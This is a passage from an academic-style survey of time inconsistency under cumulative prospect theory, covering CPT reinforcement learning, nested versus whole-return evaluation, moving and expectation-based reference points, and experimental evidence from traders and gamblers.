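
#### Learning with probability weights

Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, include the weights. Their agent minimizes costs, and its update moves Q(s, a) towards

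CPT( c + γ · Σ_b π(b | s′) · Q(s′, b) )

where c is the immediate cost and π(b | s′) is the probability that the current policy takes action b in the next state. To estimate this score, the algorithm tries the same action from the same state many times, ranks the results and applies the weighting function to the ranks. This requires a simulator, or some other way to return to the same state repeatedly.

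The recursion that Ramasubramanian and colleagues analyse does not quite match the algorithm. It averages over the next states before applying CPT, so the weights act only on the randomness of the immediate cost, whereas the algorithm ranks the sampled next states themselves. They also state that the recursion is a contraction if the value functions are invertible and differentiable with non-increasing slopes. The function u(x) = 2x meets these conditions, but with γ = 0.9 the recursion then multiplies differences by 1.8. The slope must also be below 1/γ, as in Borkar and Chandak's analysis. The experiments meet this condition because every cost is at least 1 and the exponent is 0.88.

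In the experiments, an agent has to reach a goal on grids with obstacles to avoid. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9. In the larger grid, an ordinary square carries a penalty of 1 and the four obstacles carry penalties of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained two CPT agents, one with CPT-SARSA and one with an actor-critic method, and compared them with ordinary Q-learning over 100 runs. The table gives the average number of visits to each obstacle per run.

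| Cost of the obstacle | Q-learning | CPT-SARSA | CPT actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.82 | 0.01 | 1.87 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 4.55 | 0.03 | 1.42 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that the CPT agents behave more like a person, who might take a longer route to avoid an obstacle. But they tested no people, and the baseline is suspiciously poor. The Q-learning agent incurs a cost of about 490 per run at obstacles, compared with about 2 for CPT-SARSA. An agent that had learned to minimize expected cost would also avoid obstacles, so the gap probably reflects incomplete training more than a difference in preferences.

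### Long shots lose their appeal

Nesting changes the preferences that made CPT attractive as a description of people. An agent that evaluates five fair bets as a single gamble gives the 1/32 chance of winning them all a weight of 0.093, about three times its probability. If the agent evaluates the bets step by step, the weight falls to w(1/2)^5 = 0.016, about half the probability. An agent that overvalues a lottery ticket would therefore undervalue the same prize if it had to win five coin flips to get it.

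The size and direction of this effect depend on the weighting function. Under w(p) = √p, which satisfies the product rule, the two weights are equal. The function in Lin's career example is close to √p and gives the long shot a weight of 0.22 in the whole gamble and 0.17 in the nested one, so it remains heavily overweighted. Lin's finding that nested CPT makes people bolder therefore does not hold for Tversky and Kahneman's function.

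Nesting shrinks the weight of unlikely large losses in the same way. Suppose a casino offers three fair $1 bets, and a nested agent has the parameters of Barberis's main example (α = 0.95, d = 0.5, λ = 1.5). The agent measures its winnings from its wealth on arrival and works backward, replacing later bets with their certainty equivalents. It plans to leave after a win and to keep betting while it is behind. This plan has a 1/8 chance of losing $3. That chance gets a weight of 0.213 when the agent judges the visit as a whole, but only 0.354³ = 0.044 when it judges one bet at a time. The plan scores 0.04 bet by bet, so the agent enters, but −0.64 as a whole.

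The nested agent never regrets its plan, but it takes a gamble that a CPT agent evaluating the final outcomes would reject. Nesting changes other risk measures too. Shapiro and Li report that among coherent risk measures that depend solely on the distribution, only the expectation and the worst case equal their own nested versions.

### Shorter steps, larger distortions

A modeller can often choose whether a step lasts a day or a minute. If the final distribution stays the same, this choice makes little difference to expected return, but it may completely change a nested CPT agent's decision.

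Suppose an agent with linear values has $100 and faces n fair coin flips, each of which wins or loses 1/√n dollars. The standard deviation of the final amount is $1 for every n, and its distribution approaches a normal curve as n grows. At d = 0.65, the better outcome of each flip gets a weight of 0.439 and the worse one 0.561, so each flip lowers the nested score by 0.122/√n, and all n flips together lower it by 0.122 · √n.

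| Number of flips | Size of each flip | Whole-return score | Nested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 100 | $0.10 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| 10,000 | $0.01 | 99.8 | 87.8 |

The formula holds while every amount is a gain. If the agent is $100 in debt, the better outcome gets more weight and each flip raises the score. At the reference point, the gain and loss cancel and the score stays at zero, provided there is no loss aversion and the weights are the same for gains and losses. A nested agent that can trade often therefore becomes extremely averse to small risks when far ahead and extremely keen on them when far behind.

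The effect is even stronger for a small recurring danger. Suppose a person has a 0.1% chance of dying each month and values months of life linearly. The average remaining life is 1,000 months. With d = 0.65, the whole-life CPT score is higher, nearly 1,200 months, because CPT overweights the small chance of a very long life. In the nested calculation, the weight of surviving a month is w(0.999) = 0.983, as if the danger were almost 17 times as great, and the score is only 60 months. With yearly steps, the nested score is 155 months.

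Brihaye and colleagues studied the whole-return version in finite MDPs but left open how it relates to the nested version. The coin-flip example shows that no single bound on the difference between the two versions holds for every number of steps.

### Do people evaluate step by step?

Nesting would be a reasonable model of someone who experiences each step separately. An investor who checks a portfolio every evening may feel each day's change as a gain or a loss and give little thought to the final result. In that case, the model's step length should match how often the investor looks, rather than being chosen for the programmer's convenience.

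However, the recursion only partly matches this kind of narrow evaluation. Someone who judged each day in isolation would add up a separate CPT score for each day's result. The nested agent instead scores each day's result together with the value of its entire future, so it combines a short-sighted treatment of risk with perfect foresight. The agent may even be willing to pay to have all the uncertainty resolved at once.

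Existing evidence for CPT does not establish whether people apply it at every step or to the whole return. *Probabilistically distorted risk-sensitive infinite-horizon dynamic programming* (2018) recommends a CPT-based recursion for modelling human decisions because CPT has substantial empirical support. But the experiments behind the 1992 estimates used gambles with a single draw, for which the nested and whole-return scores are identical.

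### Weights that change over time

One could choose later weights that preserve the original score instead of applying the same weighting function at every step. In the two-flip problem with prizes of $50 and $100, the whole-return score of flipping again is 29.3. The nested calculation gives the same score if the second flip has a weight of 0.293/0.439 = 0.668 instead of 0.439. After heads, the agent then values flipping at 66.8, prefers it to the $50, and carries out its plan.

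Ma, Wong and Zhang develop this idea in *Time-Consistent Conditional Expectation under Probability Distortion* (2021). Their weighting functions vary with time and the current state so that the tower property holds and the initial score stays the same. The method works only for a restricted class of payoffs, which in the basic case must rise with the underlying state. Some restriction is necessary because no single weight on the second flip can reproduce the original score in both versions of the two-flip problem. The version that pays $100 after tails would need a weight of 0.286 to reproduce its original score of 59.9.

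Letting the weights vary with step size can also keep the total distortion from growing as steps get shorter. If the weight of an even chance is 1/2 − c/√n for some constant c, then n flips of size 1/√n lower the score by 2c in total, whatever n is. The agent behaves as though the walk had a slight downward trend. But the distortion of each flip then shrinks to zero as n grows, so the agent no longer has the fixed weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman measured.

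In *Forward Rank-Dependent Performance Criteria* (2021), He, Strub and Zariphopoulou start from the investor's preferences today and let them evolve with the market, rather than fixing them at a final date and working backwards. They require that an optimal policy stays optimal, and find that this leaves only two possibilities. Either the probability weighting is so pessimistic that the investor never buys risky assets, or its slope is determined by the prices of payoffs in different states of the market. In the second case, the weighting has to match the market, so it can reflect little of the investor's psychology.

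Shapiro and Li's later criteria are more flexible but give less guidance. To justify a chosen policy against an alternative, Shapiro and Li consider only outcomes in which the chosen policy costs no more at the current step. Under the resulting criteria, the chosen policy has a cost of zero at every stage, and every other policy costs at least that much. Because the criteria depend on the policy they are supposed to justify, they cannot help an agent choose a policy.

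A more general approach is to ask which preferences allow a recursion. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) assumes that if one plan is at least as good as another in every possible next state, the first plan is also at least as good now. Nested CPT satisfies this condition, but whole-return CPT violates it in the two-flip problem, where keeping the $50 is better after heads and no different after tails, yet planning to keep it is worse at the start.

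Haskell's condition still allows attitudes to risk to depend on the past, for example on wealth or habits formed by earlier consumption. The agent does not have to remember its whole history. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same state, the agent is indifferent between them under every common plan, and the same remains true after any common next step. Merging histories this way gives the smallest memory that supports the recursion. This memory can include the effect of earlier gains and losses, but not prizes in branches that never occurred, so it cannot reproduce whole-return CPT.

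## Moving reference points as a second source of inconsistency

Plans can also reverse without probability weighting if the reference point moves. Suppose an agent with the 1992 value function and undistorted probabilities has lost $10 and can now bet another $10 on a fair coin flip.

| Reference point | Stop | Bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial wealth | −17.1 | ½ · 0 − ½ · 31.4 = −15.7 | Bet |
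| Current wealth | 0 | ½ · 7.6 − ½ · 17.1 = −4.7 | Stop |

Before the loss, the agent measures outcomes from its initial wealth and plans to bet. If its reference point has moved to its current wealth by the time it has to choose, it refuses. The odds and the amounts of money are the same in both rows. The agent plans to bet because winning would return it to its initial wealth, and because its value function is convex over losses, so a further loss hurts less than the first. Once the reference point has moved, the bet is an even chance of a gain or an equal loss, which a loss-averse agent turns down.

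A plan can also reverse after a gain, but the bet must be more favorable. Before winning $10, an agent plans to follow the win with a coin flip that would either win it $13 more or lose the $10, because it values accepting the flip at 7.9 and refusing at 7.6. Once it has won and its reference point has moved up by $10, it refuses, because it now values accepting at −3.8 and refusing at 0.

### When a moving reference point causes inconsistency

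If the reference point r stays fixed and probabilities are undistorted, the agent maximizes E[v(W_T − r)], where W_T is final wealth. This is expected utility of final wealth with a kinked utility function, so a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal later. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) fixes the reference point at the initial state, and can therefore attribute all the inconsistency in its CPT example to probability weighting.

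A reference point that moves does not have to cause inconsistency either. Suppose it follows a known rule,

R_t = R_{t−1} + a · (W_t − R_{t−1})

where a is the speed of adaptation, and the agent's objective at every date is E[v(W_T − R_{T−1})], which compares final wealth with the reference point just before the last step. Adding R to the state, like accumulated reward, gives an ordinary Bellman recursion. An agent that will have adapted fully to the $10 loss knows from the start that the second bet will score −4.7, so it never plans to take it.

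Several investment models treat adaptation in this way. In *Dynamic Trading with Reference Point Adaptation and Loss Aversion*, the number of shares the investor holds is a V-shaped function of earlier gains and losses. In *Multi-period portfolio choice under loss aversion with dynamic reference point*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) find that the investor's holding is a piecewise linear function of the gap between wealth and the reference level.

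Consistent preferences of this kind can still be strange. With full adaptation (a = 1), the agent would choose $10 on the last day over $20 today, because by then it would be used to the $20 and value it at zero.

Inconsistency arises when the agent at time t maximizes E[v(W_T − R_t)], judging final wealth by its current reference point, because its later selves then have different utility functions. Similarly, *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty* (2025) models an investor whose risk aversion changes with an observable state. This makes the objective time inconsistent, and the paper solves for an equilibrium policy.

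Precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents differ here as they do under probability weighting. Suppose a fair coin flip wins $24 or loses $10, and after a loss the agent may bet another $10 at even odds. Measured from the original reference point, the game has a value of 0.34 if the agent plans to take the second bet and −0.34 if it does not. A precommitted agent enters and takes the second bet if it loses the first. A naive agent enters with the same plan but stops after a loss, because its reference point has moved to its new wealth. A sophisticated agent foresees this change and does not enter.

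### Investors who do not foresee the change

In *Failing to Foresee the Updating of the Reference Point*, Strub and Li (2020) study a loss-averse investor who trades at discrete dates and whose reference point changes over time. They simulate five types of this investor and ask which best matches real investors. The types are listed in *Moris Simon Strub's paper published by Operations Research* (2020), a summary from Strub's university, SUSTech. One type commits to a plan at the start. The other four differ in whether they foresee the updating and whether they update their reference point by a recursive or a non-recursive rule.

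A recursive rule computes the new reference point from the old one and the latest price. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $140 and falls back to $100. If the reference point starts at $100 and moves halfway to each new price, it goes to $120 and then $110. A non-recursive rule can keep using the purchase price. For example, the average of the purchase price and the current price goes to $120 and then back to $100.

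With frequent trading, only the investor who fails to foresee the updating and uses the non-recursive rule keeps investing in risky assets throughout. The other four soon move all their money into the risk-free asset. The choice of rule may matter because a recursive reference point can catch up with the price quickly. If the price falls by $10, a reference point that moves halfway to the new price at each trade is within a cent of it after ten trades, and the investor is back at the point where loss aversion makes small bets least attractive. A non-recursive reference point that averages the purchase price and the current price stays $5 away from the new price.

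Separate evidence supports a non-recursive rule. In the experiments of *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, a combination of the first and last prices describes people's reference prices best, with smaller weights on the prices in between. According to *Multi-period investment strategies under Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2016), Strub and Li's non-recursive investor also shows the disposition effect, unlike Ebert and Strack's naive agent.

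SUSTech concludes that people cannot foresee their reference point updating. The simulations support only the weaker conclusion that an investor without this foresight behaves more realistically than the other four simulated investors. People may keep holding shares for reasons that none of the five versions includes.

### Expectations as the reference point

So far the reference point has depended on past wealth or prices. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, propose that the reference point is what a person recently expected to happen. In their model, an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 but receives $50,000 experiences a loss, whatever they earned before.

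In this model, total utility is ordinary consumption utility plus gain–loss utility, and there is no probability weighting. If the person was uncertain, they compare the outcome with everything they thought possible. For someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100, receiving $50 is a gain relative to $0 and a loss relative to $100.

#### Plans that create their own reference point

A person's expectations depend on what they plan to do, so a plan helps set the reference point by which they will judge it. Suppose a shopper values a pair of $80 shoes at $100, weights gain–loss and consumption utility equally, and has λ = 2.25.

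| | Buy | Do not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to buy | 100 − 80 = 20 | 80 − 2.25 · 100 = −145 |
| Expected not to buy | 20 + 100 − 2.25 · 80 = −60 | 0 |

A shopper who expected to buy the shoes buys them because going without would feel like a loss, while one who expected not to buy doesn't, because they would feel the loss of the money. At any price between about $62 and $163, both plans are personal equilibria, meaning that the person is willing to carry out either one given the expectations it creates. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people choose the equilibrium with the highest expected utility, called the preferred personal equilibrium, so this shopper buys if the price is below $100.

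The best plan may not be an equilibrium. Suppose the shoes are equally likely to be free or to cost $50. The only equilibrium is to buy at either price, but a sufficiently loss-averse shopper would be better off if they could not buy, because paying $50 after hoping to pay nothing is so painful. With the weights above, λ would have to exceed 7 for this to happen, far more than the usual estimates.

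#### Spending more than planned

Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, extend the model to several periods. People also react to news about future consumption, which has a weight γ of at most 1, while news about current consumption has a weight of 1.

Suppose someone has $100 to spend over two periods, with logarithmic consumption utility and the same λ and weight on gain–loss utility (η = 1) as the shopper. The best plan is to spend $50 in each period. But someone who expects to do this can get a pleasant surprise by spending a little more now, which also brings bad news about the next period. The surprise multiplies the utility gained from an extra dollar now by 1 + η, and the bad news multiplies the utility lost next period by 1 + γηλ. The person therefore abandons the plan if γ is below 1/λ, or 0.44.

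The best plan they will keep to satisfies

(1 + η) · m′(c₁) = (1 + γηλ) · m′(c₂)

where m′ is marginal consumption utility and c₁ and c₂ are spending in the two periods. For γ = 0.2, they spend about $58 now and $42 later. They expected to do so, so they get no pleasant surprise, only a worse division of the money.

Kőszegi and Rabin call this beliefs-based time inconsistency and stress that the underlying preferences are time consistent. The conflict arises because people consider how a plan will change their expectations when they make it, but treat those expectations as given when they are about to spend.

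Uncertainty about wealth makes the problem worse. With γ = 0.6, the person keeps to the equal split if they know their wealth in advance. If their wealth is sufficiently uncertain until just before they spend, they overspend at every wealth level, and at the median they spend 57% in the first period. A definite plan discourages overspending because any cut in future consumption counts entirely as a loss. If the person already thought they might have less to spend later, the cut counts partly as a smaller gain, which hurts less than a loss.

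Pagel applies these preferences to consumption over a lifetime. Consumption is low early in life because people save as a precaution, and it declines towards the end because they overconsumed earlier.

Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that their predictions may be hard to test because it is often unclear what someone expected before a decision. They also note that people often underestimate how much new circumstances will change their preferences. Their model assumes that people foresee these changes, while Strub and Li's most realistic investor does not foresee them.

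### How quickly people adapt

In the opening example, the agent refuses the second bet once its reference point has moved about $3.35, or a third of the loss, towards its current wealth. The fraction stays the same if the loss and the bet are scaled by the same factor, because the value function is a power function.

Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2006), in *Reference Point Adaptation*, measured how far people's reference points move. They asked finance students to imagine that a share they had bought for $30 had risen to $36 a month later, and to name the price this month that would make them just as happy again. A student whose reference point was still $30 would answer $36, and one whose reference point had moved all the way to $36 would answer $42. The average answer was $40.24, which implies that the reference point had moved up by $4.24. When the share instead fell to $24, the answers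 implied a downward move of $2.51, or 42% of the loss. For a losing share held alongside a winning one, the move was $1.55, or 26% of the loss.

Imagined feelings may predict actual choices poorly, so Arkes and colleagues also ran an experiment with 100 students whose pay depended on their trades. A share bought for $20 had risen to $26 or fallen to $14, and a coin flip was about to move its price by another $4. The students stated the lowest price at which they would sell before the flip. The reference points that best explained these prices had moved by an average of $5.93 after gains and $5.34 after losses.

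The finding that people adapt more to gains than to losses is more reliable than these amounts. Arkes and colleagues used a value exponent of 0.2 instead of 0.88 to fit as many answers as possible. A student who asked $14 for the losing share had adapted by $5.99 if the exponent is 0.2, but by only about $3.34 if it is 0.88. They report that the difference between gains and losses appeared even stronger with an exponent of 0.5.

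They suggest that people adapt in ways that make them feel better. Accepting a gain as final is pleasant and makes the next gain more enjoyable, while accepting a loss as final is painful. If reference points rise more easily than they fall, they will tend to drift towards the highest price so far. An earlier trading experiment by Uri Gneezy found that this price best described people's reference points. *Optimal Stopping with Behaviorally Biased Agents* (2021) cites experiments by Schunk and Winter in which people searching for a good offer behaved as if their reference point were the best offer they had seen.

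Adaptation to losses also takes time. In a repeated-decision experiment in *Why Do Investors Sell Losers?* (Lee, Kräussl and colleagues, 2010), reference points fell further when the total loss was larger and when people had been losing for longer. An investor may therefore hold on to a losing share at first, as planned, and abandon the plan only later.

### Telling the two sources apart

Probability weighting and a moving reference point can push behaviour in opposite directions. We can see this in the game where a fair flip wins $24 or loses $10 by comparing what the agent plans to do after a loss with what it then does. The weighting parameter is d = 0.65 where weighting applies.

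| Agent | Plan before the first flip | Choice after losing $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference point, no weighting | Bet | Bet |
| Moving reference point, no weighting | Bet | Stop |
| Fixed reference point, weighting | Stop | Bet |
| Moving reference point, weighting | Stop | Stop |

With probability weighting and a fixed reference point, the agent initially plans to stop after a first loss because it overweights the 1/4 chance of losing $20 (the plan to bet again is worth −9.2, and the plan to stop is worth −7.5). After the first loss, the chance of losing $20 is 1/2, which the agent underweights, so it bets again (betting is worth −13.8, and stopping is worth −17.1). If the reference point also moves, the agent stops as planned, and an observer would see no reversal even though both sources of inconsistency are present.

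The two sources of inconsistency do not always cancel out. In Barberis's five-bet casino, a naive agent with a fixed reference point would chase its losses to the end, but one whose reference point always equals its current wealth plays three bets and then leaves, whatever the results. The agent with the moving reference point still breaks its plan to leave if it loses the first bet, because whenever at least three bets remain, it can find a new skewed plan with a positive score. Ebert and Strack's never-stopping result also holds for a reference point that moves in this way, but not for one based on expectations, which depend on what the agent will do later.

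Researchers can separate the two sources by asking people for their plans while varying the probability of the first loss. Without probability weighting, this probability multiplies the scores of both options equally, so it cannot affect the plan. With weighting and a fixed reference point, the agent plans to take the second bet only if the probability of the first loss is above about 91%.

An experiment can also shift the reference point without changing the odds. Arkes and colleagues did this by having students sell a share and buy it back at the same price. In the paid experiment, this increased adaptation of the reference point by an average of $0.39. If people then take less risk after a loss, as in the realization effect, probability weighting alone cannot explain the change, because the possible final outcomes and their probabilities are the same.

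## What people do: laboratory and field evidence

A direct test of time inconsistency is to ask people for their plans and see whether they follow them. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, did this with brokerage records and a series of experiments. They found that people tend to plan to stop early after losses and continue after gains, but then do roughly the opposite, like the naive gambler in Barberis's casino.

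### Traders who move their limits

In a 2023 version of the paper, Heimer and colleagues describe the brokerage records, which cover 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries and 15.6 million positions between June 2013 and August 2015. Most trades were bets on exchange rates, usually with borrowed money, and the median position lasted 3.6 hours. The brokerage required traders to set two limits when they opened a position: the largest loss they would accept and the gain at which they would sell. They could later move either limit or close the position by hand.

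In a loss-exit plan, the loss limit is closer to the purchase price than the gain limit is. In a gain-exit plan, the gain limit is closer. Of the traders, 46% chose a loss-exit plan most often and 32% a gain-exit plan. The other 22% mostly kept the brokerage's default, which set both limits equally far from the purchase price. Barberis's model predicts that traders start with a loss-exit plan, but fewer than half usually did.

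After a loss, traders most often moved their loss limit further away, and after a gain they most often sold before the price reached their gain limit. Adjusted for borrowing, the median position opened with the gain limit 3.9 percentage points further away than the loss limit, and closed with the loss limit 5.5 points further away than the gain limit. Heimer and colleagues simulated the returns traders would have earned by keeping their original limits and found a slight positive skew of 0.3. The actual returns had a skew of −3.29, with many small gains and a few large losses.

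Traders may revise a limit for reasons other than time inconsistency. *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) examines the use of such revisions as evidence. One difficulty is that people may revise a plan because they have learned something. The short holding times make important news less likely, but a trader may still take a price fall as a reason to expect a recovery. The traders also knew they could move their limits, so some may have entered numbers they never meant to keep.

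### Twenty-six coin flips

The main experiment removes these difficulties. Heimer and colleagues recruited 295 people online and offered them fair coin flips, each of which won or lost 50 cents. They divided the participants into three groups:

- 97 people could accept or refuse a single flip;
- 99 people could play up to 26 flips and stop after any of them;
- 99 people could also play up to 26 flips, but first had to set a gain limit and a loss limit, which then bound them.

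Comparing the last two groups shows how plans differ from choices. People had a reason to state the limits they wanted because the limits were binding. The plans and choices came from different people, so nobody could choose just to match an earlier answer.

Of the 94 people who set limits and then played, 84% had a loss-exit plan and 7% had a gain-exit plan. The average gain limit was $7.99 and the average loss limit was $4.20. The next table compares people who won the first flip with people who lost it. A positive number means the winners were more likely to keep playing past the given round.

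| Still playing after round | Planned difference (percentage points) | Actual difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3 | −19 |
| 3 | +12 | −27 |
| 6 | +8 | −26 |
| 10 | +12 | −10 |

Chance alone decides who wins the first flip, so the actual differences in the early rounds show how people react to winning and losing. By round 10, the actual difference is no longer statistically significant. The plans would have ended with a loss 49% of the time and a gain 40%, whereas the people who chose as they went along ended with a loss 36% of the time and a gain 48%.

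People who enter without a binding plan may differ from those who enter with one. To check whether this explained the difference between plans and choices, Heimer and colleagues assumed that everyone who refused to play without a binding plan would have had a loss-exit plan. They then randomly removed the same number of people with loss-exit plans from the group that had binding plans. The difference between plans and choices remained.

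### Which models reproduce the pattern

Heimer and colleagues compared theories by simulating agents with a wide range of parameters and checking whether the agents behaved like the participants. They did not estimate parameters for each person or measure each theory's statistical fit. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, one of the alternative theories, gives extra weight to immediate consumption.

| Model | Plays the 26 flips? | Plan | Later behaviour |
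|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with risk aversion | No | – | – |
| Quasi-hyperbolic discounting | No | – | – |
| Rank-dependent utility | For some parameters | Loss-exit | Usually plays to the end, whatever happens |
| CPT, reference point moves every round | For some parameters | Loss-exit | Stops equally soon after gains and losses |
| CPT, reference point stays at the start | For some parameters | Usually loss-exit | Stops early after gains and chases losses |

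Only the last model reproduces the average participant's behaviour. The comparison also counts against Strub and Li's model because their investor, who does not foresee that the reference point will move, stops earlier than planned to the same extent after gains and losses.

The match is only qualitative. Every simulated CPT agent with a loss-exit plan chooses the smallest possible loss limit and a gain limit it can never reach. Such an agent plans to leave after losing the first flip and play on after winning it, so its planned difference in the first row of the earlier table would be 100 percentage points. The participants' planned difference was 3 points, and their average loss limit allowed about eight net losses.

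The choice of 26 rounds is also a problem. Barberis's simple plan first attracts an agent with the median parameters of 1992 at 26 rounds, but that plan includes leaving when earlier winnings fall back to zero, a rule that a pair of fixed limits cannot express. Heimer and colleagues report from simulations that the median agent also enters with fixed limits. But an exact calculation with each flip worth one unit, a loss limit of one flip and no gain limit gives a CPT value of about −0.23, so the agent should refuse. In the experiment, 95% of the people with limits played. If CPT explains their choice, they must have been less loss averse than the median student of 1992 or have weighted probabilities more strongly.

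Heimer and colleagues also tested people's interest in skewness more directly. They offered another 148 people a choice between a sure amount and two one-off lotteries. One lottery had the positive skewness of the stated plans, and the other had the skewness of the actual choices. About 76% took a lottery, and 77% of those picked the positively skewed one. People therefore seem to like the distribution that a loss-exit plan produces, even when they have no later decisions to make. But any theory in which people like positive skewness can explain this result, not just cumulative prospect theory.

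#### Which choice is the mistake?

If people's choices conflict with their plans, either could serve them better. Heimer and colleagues tried to settle which does by asking 160 people, after the first flip, for the most they were willing to lose and gain in total. The answers again had the loss-exit pattern, whether the first flip was a win or a loss. Heimer and colleagues take this as support for judging people's welfare by their original plans.

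However, people asked about their total limits may make a new plan for the remaining 25 flips. A naive CPT agent would also say that it plans to leave after losses. With the median parameters and one flip lost, a plan to leave after one more net loss and otherwise play to the end scores about −1.7, compared with −2.25 for leaving at once. The agent would abandon this plan too, so its answer would not show that it regards its later choices as mistakes.

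### Realized and paper losses

The explanation of loss-chasing in these experiments assumes that the reference point stays where it was when play began. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, found that whether it stays there depends on whether people have settled their losses. A loss is realized when money changes hands. Until then, it is a paper loss.

In Imas's first experiment, people could stake up to $2 on each of four throws of a die. They had a 1/6 chance of getting back seven times the stake, and otherwise lost it. After the third throw, one group handed over the cash they had lost, and the other only learned their balance. Among the roughly 50 people who had lost all three throws, those who had paid reduced their next stake by an average of 15 cents, while those with a paper loss raised it by an average of 23 cents. Imas calls this difference the realization effect. Under CPT,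 a person with a paper loss can still hope to get back to the old reference point, whereas paying moves the reference point to current wealth.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated the experiment with 203 people in Mannheim. Among the 115 who were at a loss, people reduced their stakes by 12 cents after paying but hardly raised them after a paper loss. The difference between the two, 16 cents, was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With the two samples pooled, the difference is 24 cents and significant.

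Merkle and colleagues also looked at people who were ahead. Those who had received their winnings staked less on the last throw than before, while those whose winnings were still on paper staked more. The difference was 22 cents, and Imas's original data show a similar pattern for 24 people. Almost nobody with a paper gain staked more than they had won, which suggests that they treated their winnings as money they could afford to lose. In Imas's model, a paper gain can make people more cautious, so Merkle and colleagues explain the result with a different model, in which earlier gains cushion later losses.

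The realization effect seems to occur only when a bet offers a small chance of a large win. Merkle and colleagues found no significant effect in two further experiments (304 people in total) that used symmetric or negatively skewed bets. In *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, Nielsen (2019) also found little difference between realized and paper outcomes among people who mostly chose negatively skewed lotteries. These people took more risk after gains and less after losses, so loss-chasing is not universal.

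Field studies give some support to the idea that people take less risk after a realized loss than after a paper loss. *A Clean Slate* (Zhang, Imas and Clark, 2024) describes Swiss casino records in which visitors took more risk after losses during a visit but less on the visit after a losing one. It also cites a study of retail traders who were less likely to reinvest after a forced sale at a loss than after a paper loss. In an experiment with lottery tickets, though, people chased losses whether or not they had realized them.

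Zhang and colleagues tested whether realization could help gamblers. In their experiment, 689 people who had gambled in the past year placed nine bets on a simulated website. After the sixth bet, about half withdrew their remaining money and deposited it on a second site. This led people without gambling problems to bet significantly less, but had no significant effect on people who had such problems or were at risk of them. Participants received a flat fee, so they had no money of their own at stake.

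### Chasing without a stated plan

Betting records alone can show that people chase losses, but not that they had planned otherwise. Lambrecht (2023), in *More skill, less bias?*, studied online poker matches between two players, focusing on the 200 most frequent players in each of three data sets. He classed players as chasers if they were significantly less likely to end a session when behind than when ahead.

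Chasers, who tended to continue when behind, earned more overall than unbiased players because they were more skilled and played more often, but chasing reduced their profits by about half. Players who tended to continue when ahead earned less than unbiased players. Some chasers may have been professionals who planned to play until they reached an income target, in which case their behaviour was consistent with their plans.

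### Testing the principles one at a time

Experiments can also test which principle of dynamic choice people violate. Heimer and colleagues summarize a 1998 study by Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, who used the common-ratio effect to test four principles separately. Three correspond to the premises in Lotito's version of the argument for expected utility: separability to consequentialism, timing independence to dynamic consistency, and reduction to the premise of the same name. The fourth, frame independence, requires people in the two-flip problem to make the same decision before the first coin lands, whether they are choosing an action for the second coin or choosing between two complete plans.

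Cubitt and his co-authors found a violation only of timing independence. This is evidence against Machina's agent as a description of people, since that agent violates separability, and against the nested agent, which violates reduction. (An experiment can of course miss a small violation.)

The study does not distinguish naive agents from sophisticated ones. With prizes of $50 and $100, both types would commit to flipping again if they had to decide before the first coin landed, but would keep the $50 if they could decide afterwards. Heimer and colleagues also point out that the participants did not experience gains or losses before choosing, so the study could not show how people react to them.

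Several two-round experiments compared how people planned to bet after a gain or a loss with what they then did. Rachel Barkan and Jerome Busemeyer (2003) required people to take a first gamble and asked whether they would take a second one after a gain and after a loss. People planned to bet more after a loss. In experiments by Matteo Ploner and by Eduardo Andrade and Ganesh Iyer, people planned to bet more after a gain. In all three studies, people then took more risk after losing than after winning. Actual behaviour was more uniform across the studies than plans were, perhaps partly because people cannot produce much skewness with only two bets, particularly if they have to accept the first one.

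### Salience and regret

Other theories can also explain why people make a skewed plan and then abandon it. In salience theory, people pay more attention to an outcome the more it differs from the alternative, and they give its probability extra weight. *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model* (Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey, 2023) applies this theory to a naive agent who holds an asset whose price moves randomly.

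An agent who follows salience theory likes a plan with a small loss limit and a distant gain limit, because the large gain stands out. But unlike Ebert and Strack's naive CPT agent, this agent stops if the price has a steep enough downward trend. Under CPT, decision weights depend on a bet's probabilities, so the agent distorts them as strongly in a bet over cents as in one over dollars. Under salience theory, the distortion depends on the amounts. When all the outcomes are close together, they attract nearly equal attention, so the agent weights them almost correctly. Moving the limits closer to the current price therefore doesn't make it attractive to continue when the downward trend is steep.

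In the experiment, participants chose when to sell assets whose prices had either no trend or a downward one. They set an upper and a lower limit. When the price reached one, they could sell or set new limits. More than 70% of the median participant's limits formed loss-exit plans, and 93% of participants revised their first plan at least once. About 95% started to gamble when the price had no trend, but only 60% did when the downward trend was steepest. Participants also sold earlier when the trend was steeper. Those who preferred skewed lotteries in separate one-off choices also chose more loss-exit plans.

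These results contradict the prediction that naive CPT agents never stop, whatever the trend. They are weaker evidence against probability weighting itself, because the prediction requires agents to be able to reset their limits at any instant and over any distance, which a person at a computer cannot do. Participants could also revise their plans without penalty, so their first limits may not have been firm intentions.

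Regret is another possible explanation for holding on. In a 2021 paper, Philipp Strack and Paul Viefers model an agent that regrets not having stopped at an earlier, better price. This agent tends to continue until it can again get the best price it has passed up, and many participants in their laboratory experiment behaved this way. For such an agent, a price of $10 that has fallen from $15 is different from a price of $10 that has never been higher. In Barberis's Markovian model, the two situations are the same if the same number of bets remain.

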